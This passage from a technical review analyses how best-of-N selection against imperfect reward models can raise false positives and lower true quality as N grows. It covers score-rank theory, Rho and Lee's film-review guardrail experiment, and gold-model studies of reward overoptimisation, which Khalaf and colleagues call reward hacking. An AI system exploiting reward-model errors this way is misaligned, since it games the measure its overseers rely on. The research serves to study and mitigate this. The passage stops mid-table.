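An extra draw changes the result only if it beats the current winner, and the gain or loss is then the difference in Q between their ranks. Gui and colleagues show that the chance of the current winner ranking below a given u and the extra draw ranking above it is u^N(1 − u), which is largest at u = N/(N + 1). So as N grows, the effect of an extra draw depends on changes in Q at higher and higher ranks.

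They prove from this that the mean can't have more turning points in N than Q has in u. If Q never falls, neither does the mean. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, so does the mean, and once an extra draw stops raising the mean, no later draw will raise it. The mean over a set of prompts can rise and fall more than once, because the easy prompts may peak at a small N and the hard ones at a large N.

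Khalaf and colleagues make a stronger claim, that for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the mean either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. This holds when Q turns at most once, but not in general. For example, if responses are acceptable only when they rank between 0.5 and 0.95 or above 0.9999, the mean is 0.45 at N = 1, 0.75 at N = 4, 0.02 at N = 100 and almost 1 at N = 100,000, so it turns twice.

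The same theorem applies to false positives if we replace Q(u) with b(u) above the pass mark and with zero below it. The new curve jumps up at m. If b falls above m, the curve has one peak, so the false positive probability on that prompt either rises and then falls or falls from the start. If b is flat or rising above m, the probability rises at every N. A count that is still rising at N = 32 is consistent with either case, because on a prompt where m is close to 1 the probability may peak at a much larger N.

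As the number of draws grows without limit, the mean reward approaches Q at the top rank, and the false positive probability approaches b at that rank. Dorner and colleagues proved that, with unlimited computation, best-of-N is as accurate as drawing responses until one meets a score threshold.

### Four kinds of scorer error

Q at the highest scores depends on how the scorer errs. Gui and colleagues start with a score equal to the true quality plus an independent random error, where quality has a maximum. A very high score could come from a good response or from a large error. A response of quality 1 needs an error one unit smaller than a response of quality 0 to reach the same score, so Q depends on how much likelier the smaller error is.

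The answer depends heavily on the error distribution. The Gaussian distribution is the bell curve. The Laplace distribution's tails shrink by a constant factor with each extra unit. Student's t-distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a Gaussian. The table gives the odds in favour of the smaller error for a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a Laplace with a scale of 1 and a Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

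| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 13,000 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 100 | over 10^43 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |

With Gaussian errors, evidence of quality keeps getting stronger as scores rise, so the mean never falls as N grows, and it approaches the best quality the model can produce. With Laplace errors, the evidence stops getting stronger and the mean levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score is eventually almost no evidence of quality, so the mean returns to that of a single random draw. If best-of-N helps at any N in that case, some finite N is best. For Student's t errors on a prompt where half of the responses are correct, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and between 22 and 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors barely changed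 these numbers.

The fourth case drops the assumption that errors are independent of quality. Suppose the scorer's errors vary little on good responses but widely on bad ones, perhaps because bad responses are less like its training data. Even if the errors are Gaussian, the group with the largest spread produces most of the highest scores, whatever the groups' averages are. As N grows, the mean therefore approaches that group's quality. If the worst responses have the largest spread, best-of-N eventually does worse than picking a response at random.

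These limits also settle what happens to false positives. With errors that have no upper bound, some response will clear any fixed pass mark if N is large enough, so every selected response that is unacceptable ends up as a false positive. For responses that are simply acceptable or not, the limiting false positive probabilities are:

| Scorer error | Half of responses acceptable | 2% acceptable |
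|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0% | 0% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 27% | 95% |
| Heavy-tailed | 50% | 98% |
| Gaussian, larger for unacceptable responses | 100% | 100% |

The Laplace row shows both measures rising on a hard prompt. The pass mark is 0.5, halfway between the two quality levels. A single draw is acceptable 2% of the time and a false positive, meaning a bad response that the scorer approves, 30% of the time. In the limit, the selected response is acceptable 5% of the time and a false positive 95% of the time. Mean reward therefore more than doubles, even though almost every selected response is bad.

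In the Gaussian row, the false positive probability eventually falls to zero, but for hard prompts this happens only at values of N larger than anyone would use for an ordinary prompt. With an error spread of 1 and the same pass mark, raising N from 1 to 32 increases the chance of an acceptable response from 2% to 10% and the false positive probability from 30% to 90%. A response must score above about 4.4 to be more likely acceptable than not, and only one response in 80,000 does.

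Gui and colleagues tested the theory in simulations with N up to 512, varying the overall correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95. In the main set of simulations, quality was uniformly distributed between −1.73 and 1.73. As N grew, the mean never fell with Gaussian errors and showed no statistically supported decline with Laplace errors. With Student's t errors of six or fewer degrees of freedom, it fell at every correlation tested. A higher correlation made the decline start later and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32, and the drop between the peak and N = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30.

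The mean fell most when the scorer's errors were larger on bad responses. At a correlation of 0.5, it peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 1.94, to below the average of a random draw. The mean also fell in one such simulation where the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so a scorer can be accurate on ordinary pairs and still fail among the highest-scoring responses. Simulations show only that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, and the same researchers found that declines were rare on real responses.

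### Correct and incorrect scores in competition

The same effect also appears in problems with a definite right answer, where best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct response outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses this to explain why small and large N can behave differently.

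Going from one draw to two improves accuracy if a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. At large N, the winner comes from whichever group produces more extreme scores. If both groups have Gaussian scores, the averages decide the initial direction and the spreads decide the eventual one. This gives four phases:

| | Correct scores more spread out | Incorrect scores more spread out |
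|---|---|---|
| Correct scores higher on average | Accuracy rises throughout | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Incorrect scores higher on average | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy falls throughout |

If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher average wins. Khalaf and colleagues list the same four patterns and call the one that rises and then falls "reward hacking". This pattern is the 0/1 version of the case where the scorer's errors are largest on bad responses. Here the two measures can disagree at small N, where accuracy and false positives may both rise as more winners clear the pass mark, and agree at large N, where accuracy falls and false positives keep rising.

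Yano and colleagues also estimate when incorrect responses catch up. The highest of n Gaussian scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Setting this equal for the correct and incorrect groups gives

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. The formula is very sensitive to the difference in spread. With means 1 apart, a difference of 0.4 gives an n* of about 23, and a difference of 0.25 gives about 3,000.

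Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough crossover point, not the exact best N, though they report that the two agreed well in their simulations. However, n* can be far above the best N. Suppose half of the responses are correct and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. By direct calculation, with a spread difference of 0.4, accuracy peaks at 67% when N is about 8 and is 64% at n*, which is about 23. With a difference of 0.25, accuracy peaks at 74% when N is about 30 and falls to 63% by n*, which is about 3,000. Accuracy starts to fall when extra draws begin to favour incorrect responses, well before the incorrect group's highest scores catch up with the correct group's. A developer who treated n* as a safe maximum could therefore lose much of the benefit of selection.

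To see how often the conditions for a rise and fall occur, Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. In 71% of cases, correct responses had the higher average score and incorrect responses the larger spread. This probably overstates the risk of a rise and fall, because incorrect responses can have a large spread when some of them score very low, and best-of-N never selects those responses. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, most of the reward models gave scores with a longer tail at the low end than at the high end.

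Even when the condition holds, the decline may start at too large an N to matter. One reward model scored the answers that Pythia-12B, a small and weak language model, gave to MATH problems. The averages differed by 1.5, and the variances were 2.3 and 2.5. With those figures, the formula gives an n* of more than 10^40.

### Faults that a small N cannot reveal

A scorer can work well on nearly all responses and still give its highest scores to bad ones. Suppose it scores one kind of bad response above everything else, and that kind makes up 0.1% of what the model writes. Best-of-N returns a bad response of this kind whenever at least one appears among the N draws. The probability of that is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 3% at N = 32 and 63% at N = 1,000.

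These responses clear any pass mark that a normal share of good responses can clear, so each one selected is a false positive. They add at most about three false positives per 100 prompts at N = 32, which is easy to mistake for chance, but they account for most of the outputs at N = 1,000. Testing the scorer on random pairs of responses would hardly reveal the fault, since only 0.2% of pairs would include one of them.

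Gui and colleagues show more generally that if two scorers have the same curve Q except in the top fraction δ of ranks, their mean rewards differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of the reward. For small δ, this is roughly Nδ times the range, so the fault starts to matter when N is around 1/δ. The same bound holds for false positive probabilities, with a range of 1, if the pass mark is at the same rank for both scorers.

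Results up to a given N therefore cannot guarantee that the mean will keep rising beyond it. For any curve observed up to N = K, Gui and colleagues construct a second scorer whose curve is nearly identical up to K but whose mean later returns to that of a random draw. Dorner and colleagues' result about small and large budgets in the accept/reject theory also rules out extrapolation.

Such a fault need not involve a specific kind of response. If most of a scorer's errors are Gaussian but a tiny fraction are heavy-tailed, the responses with heavy-tailed errors eventually make up nearly all the winners as N grows. Halving that fraction only doubles the N at which the problem becomes noticeable.

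## The film-review experiment that plotted both measures

In October 2025, Rho and Lee trained a small language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, then used best-of-N to pick the most positive continuation. As N went from 1 to 32, the average true positivity of the selected responses rose, but the number that cleared the pass mark without really being positive also rose, from 104 to 210. They then tested a guardrail, a gate with a stricter pass mark, which cut that number to 63.

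The published outcome counts are detailed enough to show what was given up for that reduction. Rho and Lee produced these counts using a scorer whose pass mark has a definite meaning, because they changed the choices available to the labeller.

### A labeller who can reject everything

Rho and Lee let the labeller reject every response. Economists who study how people choose between products call this the "outside option", and the associated model comes from the economist Daniel McFadden.

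In the model, the labeller attaches a value to each option and chooses the option with the highest value. Each value is a fixed reward plus a random error. The errors are drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer upper tail. This distribution leads to the choice formula from the first section, where Rᵢ is the reward of response i minus the reward of rejecting.

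Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. If the labeller picked response d, that choice contributes

R_d − log(1 + Σe^(Rⱼ))

to the total log-likelihood. A rejection contributes only the second term, because its own score is zero.

Suppose the reward model gives two responses scores of 0.5 and −0.5. It predicts a 51% chance that the labeller will pick the first, a 19% chance that they will pick the second and a 31% chance that they will reject both. If the labeller picks the first, training raises its score in proportion to 0.49 (one minus 0.51) and lowers the other in proportion to 0.19, so their average rises. If the labeller rejects both, training lowers both scores. The overall level of the scores settles where the predicted rejection rate matches the real one.

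Under the Bradley–Terry model, each label pushes the preferred response's reward up exactly as much as it pushes the other response's reward down, so the labels never move the overall level of reward.

When the data includes rejections, a response's score is the log-odds that labellers choose it over rejecting the whole set. If they choose a response three times as often as they reject the set, its score is log 3, or about 1.1.

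Resampling the data can change what a score of zero means. If labellers reject both responses in only 10% of comparisons, a developer might resample the data so that these rejections make up a third. Rho and Lee warn against this and give a formula for the resulting bias. In this example, every score would fall by 1.5, and a response that people would accept 82% of the time would score zero.

The independence assumption can also shift scores. Suppose two responses are nearly identical, and a labeller would accept each of them half the time. A labeller who dislikes one will dislike the other, so both get rejected about half the time. But if both scores are zero, the model predicts that both will be rejected only a third of the time. Fitting the data therefore lowers both scores to about −0.7. Rho and Lee call the assumption a tolerable approximation for their setting and say that tasks with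 correlated responses would need a richer model of the errors.

### Earlier "neither" labels

Labellers had a similar option in some earlier datasets. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators compared two responses on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction. They could also answer "Neither response is valid" when both were so bad that looking for a winner was pointless. Wang and colleagues were building a dataset of preferences, so they left out the annotations with this answer, which were the ones that carried information about acceptability.

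The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reserve the same label for egregious problems. If both responses follow the prompt without a critical error, the annotator should choose between them even if both need improvement. A reward model trained on these labels with the rejection formula would learn that standard and put zero near "not egregiously bad", which is well below what a company would want from a customer service system.

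The formula also has a precedent. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and may vote that both are bad. They added a fictitious bad model with a score of zero. If the two real models have scores a and b, the probability of a "both bad" vote is 1/(1 + e^a + e^b), exactly as in Rho and Lee's model with two responses. Their training data contained up to 1.5 million real comparisons. However, their scores measure how well each language model handles a given prompt, and a developer who wants to gate individual responses needs a score for each response.

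### When people use the reject option

Real labellers may reject responses for reasons unrelated to quality. *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments*, a choice experiment with health care stakeholders, notes that people may opt out to save effort or avoid a difficult decision. In a survey of 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes, *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues, 2014) found that 21.4% opted out of every choice that allowed it. The choices were about lifestyle programmes, and some patients may not have wanted one.

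Even so, the figure illustrates how habitual rejection could affect a pass mark. If 21.4% of labellers rejected everything they saw, a response that the others accepted half the time would score −0.43 instead of zero. The pass mark would be stricter than the developers intended, and they couldn't tell this from the scores alone.

The health app experiment dealt with this by splitting the question in two. Participants first had to choose between the two options, and then said whether they would rather have the chosen option or nothing. Labellers of language model responses could do the same. Their first answer would show which response they preferred, even if they then rejected it.

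Standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of language models whose versions never changed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and their share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend, so people still preferred the same models.

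Fourteen of the pairs received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and their combined share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. If two responses have equal scores, the rejection formula implies that each score fell from 1.0 to 0.5. The calculation is rough because it treats all prompts alike, but half a point is a large shift on the film-review experiment's scale, where true quality runs from −1 to 1.

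The causes of the trend are less certain than the trend itself. Chen and colleagues found it within the same voters over time and in newcomers' first votes, and it remained after they controlled for the type of prompt. But they could not see the prompts or tell whether voters applied a higher standard or read more closely. Either way, labels from 2023 would set a different pass mark from labels collected a year later.

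Chen and colleagues suggest regularly asking people about a fixed set of reference models to measure the drift. When they used other models' pairs to estimate the monthly change and subtracted it, the average trend for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could use fixed prompts and responses in the same way to decide when to move a pass mark.

### Film reviews with a simulated labeller

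Rho and Lee's experiment avoids all these complications because a program did the labelling. The language model and the reward model were both based on Gemma 3 270M, an open Google model with 270 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The reviews came from the film website IMDB. The *Dataset Card for "imdb"* describes them as "highly polar", meaning they clearly praise or condemn the film.

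They first trained the language model on 10,000 positive reviews. It saw the first 21 tokens (words or parts of words) of each review and learned to write the rest. Then they gave it the openings of 12,000 negative reviews and had it write two continuations for each. Some prompts were harder than others because the model had learned to write positive reviews and these openings came from negative ones.

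A separate sentiment classifier provided the ground truth. It estimates the probability p that a text is positive, which Rho and Lee convert to a quality score of 2(p − 0.5). The score runs from −1 to 1, and a response is acceptable if it scores above zero.

*Twitter-roBERTa-base for Sentiment Analysis* (2022), the classifier's model card, describes a model trained on about 124 million tweets that sorts text into negative, neutral and positive. If the classifier assigns a bland continuation an 85% probability of being neutral and a 10% probability of being positive, the continuation's quality score is −0.8, close to that of a hostile one. Many of the "unacceptable" responses could therefore be only lukewarm. The score also doesn't measure whether the continuation makes sense.

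To simulate a labeller, they added random Gumbel errors to the quality scores of the two continuations and to the zero score for rejection, then recorded whichever came out highest. The errors were large. Their standard deviation was about 1.28, more than the distance from a borderline response to a perfect one. The choice formula gives these probabilities:

| True quality of the two responses | Picks the first | Picks the second | Rejects both |
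|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 1 and −1 | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| 0 and 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| −1 and −1 | 21% | 21% | 58% |

Even when both responses were as bad as possible, the simulated labeller chose one of them 42% of the time. Rho and Lee trained the reward model on 10,000 of the labeller's choices and held out another 2,000 for evaluation. A small model trained on labels this noisy was bound to make mistakes, so the experiment is useful for studying false positives but is a poor guide to how often a stronger scorer would produce them.

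The simulation gave the reward model an unusual advantage because the labels came from the same formula that training assumes, with independent errors that had exactly the assumed distribution. Rejection also had a true score of zero on every prompt, so the experiment tested a single fixed standard, although one of Rho and Lee's arguments for the method is that it can learn a different standard for each prompt.

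### False positives doubled while the average rose

Rho and Lee ran standard best-of-N on openings from the IMDB test set, with the pass mark at zero. From N = 1 to N = 32, the false positive count rose from 104 to 210, and mean ground-truth reward improved to 0.486.

It isn't clear how many responses these counts cover. The text describes 1,000 test prompts, but the four outcomes at N = 32 add up to 2,000. There may have been two runs per prompt, or 2,000 prompts. If the total was also 2,000 at N = 1, false positives rose from 5.2% of selected responses to 10.5%. If it was 1,000 at N = 1, the rate hardly changed, but Rho and Lee plot both counts on one curve, so a common total is much more likely. The rise in the count is unlikely to be due to chance, since two such counts would typically differ by around 20 from random variation alone.

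Rho and Lee conclude that standard best-of-N becomes less reliable as N grows. Reliability did fall if it means few false positives per prompt, but if it means that passing answers can be trusted, the relevant measure is precision, and their text does not give enough outcomes at N = 1 to calculate it.

At N = 32, 1,749 responses passed and 210 of them were false positives, so precision was 88.0%. At N = 1 there were 104 false positives, so precision would have been the same if about 866 responses had passed. If fewer passed, raising N from 1 to 32 improved precision.

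False positives doubled, but precision could plausibly have risen or fallen. Suppose half of 2,000 single draws were acceptable. If the scorer passed 70% of the acceptable ones, there would be 700 true positives, and precision would be 87.1%, slightly worse than at N = 32. If it passed 85% of them, precision would be 89.1%, slightly better.

The total number of bad outputs is another way to judge reliability. At N = 32, 387 of the 2,000 selected responses were unacceptable. The number at N = 1 was very probably higher, because the mean was lower, but that is an inference. Bad outputs could have become more common only if more than 80% of single draws were acceptable.

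The experiment also doesn't show directly that hard prompts caused the rise in false positives. Rho and Lee say the result confirms their argument that false positives rise with N on hard prompts, but the plotted counts cover the whole test set. A mix of easy and hard prompts would produce such a rise, and so would prompts of middling difficulty with a high enough pass mark, as the theory of score ranks shows. Separate curves for prompts where the model rarely writes a positive continuation would show whether hard prompts were responsible.

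### A pass mark that rises with N

In Rho and Lee's remedy, which they call best of mini-N in-loop, the system draws a small batch of responses and compares the best one so far with a pass mark. If that response clears the mark, the system returns it and stops. Otherwise it draws another batch, up to a fixed total. If no response has cleared the mark by then, the system can return the best one anyway or withhold it.

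The guardrail's mark rises with the number of responses drawn so far, following the rule from the previous section, F(τ)^N = F(0). Rho and Lee take F from the scores of responses to hard prompts, so F(0) is the share of these responses that score zero or less. If the solution is negative, they set the mark to zero. Nearly every response that passes on a hard prompt is a false positive, so keeping the chance of passing the same as for a single draw also limits false positives.

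The calculated marks were 0.260 at N = 4, 0.380 at N = 8, 0.599 at N = 16 and 0.748 at N = 32. The last mark is demanding, because a true quality of 0.748 means that the sentiment classifier gives the response an 87% probability of being positive.

To find the hard prompts, the researchers took 500 openings from the test set and drew 150 responses for each. They counted how many responses scored above zero and used a statistical test to pick out the prompts where the true share of such responses was probably below 5%. At their significance level of 0.01, a prompt qualifies only if at most one of its 150 responses scores above zero.

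A drawback of that requirement is that the scorer's own scores determine which prompts count as hard. If the model almost never writes a good response to a prompt but the scorer passes 10% of the bad ones, about 15 of the 150 responses would score above zero, and the prompt wouldn't qualify. The calibration therefore leaves out prompts that produce many false positives at large N and keeps those on which the scorer already rejects nearly everything.

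It also means that the mark depends on very few responses. At most one in 150 of the hard-prompt scores is above zero. For N = 32, the rule sets the mark so that at most about one score in 4,800 exceeds it. If 100 of the 500 prompts qualified, they would supply 15,000 scores, and at most about three would be above the mark. Another set of draws could easily have given a noticeably different value.

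Checking after each batch weakens the rule slightly, because the formula assumes one check at each N and a system with two batches of 16 gets two chances to pass. On a prompt whose scores follow the calibration distribution, the first batch fails with probability F(0). The second must then clear the higher threshold, and all 16 of its responses fall short with probability F(0)^(1/2). The system withholds its answer only if both batches fail, which has probability F(0)^1.5. If F(0) is 149/150, the chance of passing is 1.0% instead of the intended 0.67%. With eight batches of four, it would be 1.8%.

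The order of the draws also matters. A response that scores 0.65 clears the mark if it is the best of the first 16. If the same response doesn't appear until the twentieth draw, the system rejects it because the mark has risen to 0.748. This is arbitrary for a user, since the response is equally good in both cases.

### What the guardrail gained and lost

The main test compared the guardrail, using two batches of 16, with standard best-of-N at N = 32. The table gives the four outcomes from Rho and Lee's results, along with a faster setting that keeps the mark at zero. The percentages are recalculated from the counts and differ from the published ones by at most 0.2 points.

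| | Standard, N = 32 | Guardrail | Speed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, passes | 1,539 | 1,053 | 1,510 |
| Unacceptable, passes (false positive) | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Acceptable, below the mark | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Unacceptable, below the mark | 177 | 336 | 192 |
| All unacceptable | 387 | 399 | 417 |
| Precision | 88.0% | 94.4% | 87.0% |
| Recall | 95.4% | 65.8% | 95.4% |
| False positive rate | 54.3% | 15.8% | 54.0% |
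| Answer rate | 87% | 56% | 87% |

The guardrail removed 147 of the 210 false positives (70%), and the share of passing responses that were bad fell from 12.0% to 5.6%. But the number of responses that passed also fell, from 1,749 to 1,116, and most of the lost responses were good.

The number of good responses that passed fell by 486. The guardrail put 474 more of them below the mark, and the other 12 come from the difference in how many good responses the two methods selected. So about 3.3 fewer good responses passed for each false positive avoided. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a medical information service, one of the uses that Rho and Lee suggest, but it would be a bad one for a tool that drafts film reviews.

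The guardrail did not make the selected responses any better. It selected 399 unacceptable ones, against 387 for standard best-of-N, a difference well within chance. The whole improvement came from declining to approve responses, so it reaches users only if the system also withholds them. Rho and Lee's algorithm leaves that choice open. Users would receive the following in each case:

| | Good responses received | Bad responses received | No answer |
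|---|---|---|---|
| Standard best-of-N, everything returned | 1,613 | 387 | 0 |
| Standard best-of-N, gate at zero | 1,539 | 210 | 251 |
| Guardrail, everything returned | 1,601 | 399 | 0 |
| Guardrail, failures withheld | 1,053 | 63 | 884 |

Much of the benefit was available without the guardrail. Withholding responses that scored below zero would have kept 177 bad responses from users and lost 74 good ones, or 0.4 good responses for each bad one avoided. The stricter mark then removed another 147 bad responses, but lost eight times as many good responses for each bad one avoided. The 70% figure describes only this second step. A reasonably good scorer should produce this pattern, since the lowest-scoring responses are the most likely to be bad and the responses removed by each further rise in the mark include a larger share of good ones.

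The guardrail was also stricter than necessary. It was meant to keep false positives from growing as N increased, but 63 is well below the 104 that standard best-of-N produced with a single draw. A mark between zero and 0.748 might have held the count near 104 and kept many of the good answers. The guardrail was probably too strict because Rho and Lee set the mark using the hardest prompts and then applied it to all prompts, including those where most of the high-scoring responses were good.

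### Which responses the average covers

Rho and Lee call the loss of quality negligible because mean ground-truth reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. Yet the guardrail left 44% of prompts without an approved answer. The mean most likely includes responses that the guardrail would withhold, which would make these two results consistent.

If the mean covered only approved responses, it should have risen, because the stricter mark raised precision by more than six points. For it to fall instead, the approved good responses would have to be slightly worse on average under the stricter mark than under the looser one.

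Alternatively, each withheld response may have counted as zero. The 1,053 approved good responses would then need an average quality of at least 0.885 to bring the overall mean to 0.466. That is high but not impossible for strongly positive text, so the counts alone cannot rule this out. But Rho and Lee attribute the lower reward to early exit, which stops the search before it finds the best response, and they don't mention withholding as a cause. Early exit would slightly lower the mean over all selected responses, and the reported mean did fall slightly.

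On this reading, the two headline results, an average quality of 0.466 and only 63 bad responses, describe different systems. The system that returns everything has the 0.466 average, but 399 of its 2,000 responses are bad. The system that withholds responses returns only 63 bad ones, but it gives the user nothing for 884 prompts.

A rough calculation suggests how much the average leaves out. Suppose good responses have an average quality of 0.75 and bad ones −0.61, which is consistent with the mean of 0.486 for standard best-of-N. If withheld responses count as zero, standard best-of-N with a gate at zero has a mean of 0.51, and the guardrail has a mean of 0.38. The real gap would probably be smaller, because responses that pass a strict threshold tend to be better than those that don't, but it would still probably exceed the published drop of 0.02.

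### The speed setting

The same procedure can save time instead if the mark stays at zero, so that the system stops after the first batch containing an apparently acceptable response. With two batches of 16, the average time per prompt fell by 23%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds. The number of draws probably fell by more, up to 43%, because generating 32 responses together on a graphics processor takes much less than twice as long as generating 16.

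The speed setting did slightly worse than standard best-of-N, with 225 false positives compared with 210, and 417 unacceptable responses in total compared with 387. Both differences could be due to chance. Rho and Lee recommend this setting for tasks where a slightly worse response does little harm, such as summarising unimportant documents, and warn that using it means losing the guardrail's protection.

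The comparison also helps locate the false positives. Both methods pass a prompt if at least one of up to 32 responses scores above zero. They differ only when one of the first 16 responses passes. The speed setting then stops, while standard best-of-N draws 16 more and may find a higher-scoring one.

Standard best-of-N had 15 fewer false positives, when it would have had more if those extra draws had mainly turned up bad responses with inflated scores. So there is no sign that going from 16 draws to 32 did harm on prompts that already had a passing response. Any increase in false positives over that range would have to come mostly from prompts where none of the first 16 responses passed, as the accept/reject theory predicts.

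## Experiments that report only the average reward

Rho and Lee counted false positives, but the best-known experiments on best-of-N report only an average. In the usual design, researchers treat the scores of a large reward model, called the gold model, as the true reward. They use the gold model to label pairs of responses and train a weaker scorer on those labels. The weaker scorer picks the response it scores highest out of N, and the gold model rates the picks. Researchers then publish a curve of mean gold reward against N.

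### The original gold-model experiment

The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who wanted to know how hard one can optimise against a flawed scorer before true quality falls. Human labels would have cost too much, because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the scorers had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better, so the labels contained no noise.

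Instead of plotting reward against N directly, Gao and colleagues plotted it against the distance that selection had moved the output from the original model's. They measured this by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-N is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. The formula follows from score ranks. The winner's rank u has density N·u^(N−1), while a single draw's has density 1. The divergence is the average log of that ratio, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u, and log u averages −1/N for the best of N draws. The distance is 0.6 nats at N = 4, 2.5 at N = 32, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10.0 at N = 60,000.

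If d is the square root of this distance, the fitted curve is

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in mean gold reward over a single draw. The constant α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down. The peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that d, which is four times the KL distance.

The average declines very slowly as N grows. If the peak is at N = 32, the formula gives 75% of the maximum gain at N = 4 and still 71% at N = 1,000. The average returns to that of a single draw only at around N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000. They then tested it with an experiment up to N = 60,000, and the results at large N agreed with its prediction.

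Larger scorers gave higher gold rewards, and α and β changed smoothly with scorer size. A larger language model gained less from selection because its reward was higher to begin with, but its reward peaked at almost the same distance. The amount of training data had a less regular effect. Scorers of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

In this design, the gold model's scores are correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out failures caused by errors in the gold model. If the gold model gives high scores to responses that only look good, the scorer learns to do the same, and the curve shows the result as an improvement. Gao and colleagues name this gap between the gold labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work.

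### The 2026 re-examination

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the design with newer models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the scorers had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the scorers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

To find how the best achievable reward depends on the number of comparisons, M, they took the highest point of each scorer's curve over all the values of N they tried, up to 8,192. These peaks closely followed a + b√(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest scorer. Returns to data therefore diminish quickly. By this formula, adding 150,000 comparisons to an initial 150,000 raises the reward only about three quarters as much as adding 600 to an initial 600.

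The square root of a logarithm comes from a model in which true quality is Gaussian, so the best of m responses is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and nothing better than the best of those can be identified from the data. The KL distance K sets a similar limit of √(2K), and the smaller limit applies. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log M. For best-of-N, this means drawing more responses as the scorer's training data grows.

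The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. Each fit uses ten trained scorers, and for the smallest scorer plain log M fit almost as well, with an R² of 0.990. The square-root form fit significantly better for the two larger scorers with clean labels. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M.

Aouad and colleagues also trained the two smaller scorers on noisy labels, drawn at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The trend held, but R² under best-of-N fell to 0.951 for the smallest scorer and 0.963 for the next. With noise, plain log M fitted the smallest scorer slightly better. This noise was milder than changing a random third of the labels, because it mostly affected pairs with similar gold scores. A pair whose gold scores differ by 0.5 gets the wrong label 38% of the time, compared with 5% for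 a pair whose scores differ by 3.

The law describes only the peaks, and a developer who has only the scorer can't find them because that requires the gold model. The fit also doesn't show how far the reward falls after the peak, which matters to anyone who chooses too large an N.

### A single peak, in some runs

Khalaf and colleagues studied whole curves of average reward against N. Their theorem predicts that a curve changes direction at most once, but this requires a condition on how quality varies with score rank, as the previous theory showed. They trained small scorers, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs with either clean labels or 25% random noise, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Unlike Bradley–Terry noise, random noise reverses labels on clear-cut pairs as often as on close calls.

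In some runs, mean gold reward rose to a single peak and then fell. This pattern was stronger with noisy labels and with less training data. In other runs, the reward fell from the first extra draw, so the best N was 1. A few curves fell or stayed flat at small N and then rose at large N. Khalaf and colleagues call this "reward grokking" and do not explain it.

These curves suggest that the average reward rarely changes direction more than once as N grows, but not that it always rises first. A pilot experiment at small N would have been misleading about both the runs that peaked and the runs that recovered late.

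### Pessimistic selection on GSM8K

If the average reward falls because the reward model overrates unusual responses, one remedy is to lower those responses' scores. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a second network on ordinary responses to predict the reward model's internal features. When the prediction was poor, the response was probably unlike the ordinary ones, so they subtracted a penalty proportional to the squared prediction error from its score. The system then returned the response with the highest adjusted score.

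The experiments tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and N up to 512. An answer key replaced the gold model, so mean reward was the share of correct answers. Each table cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
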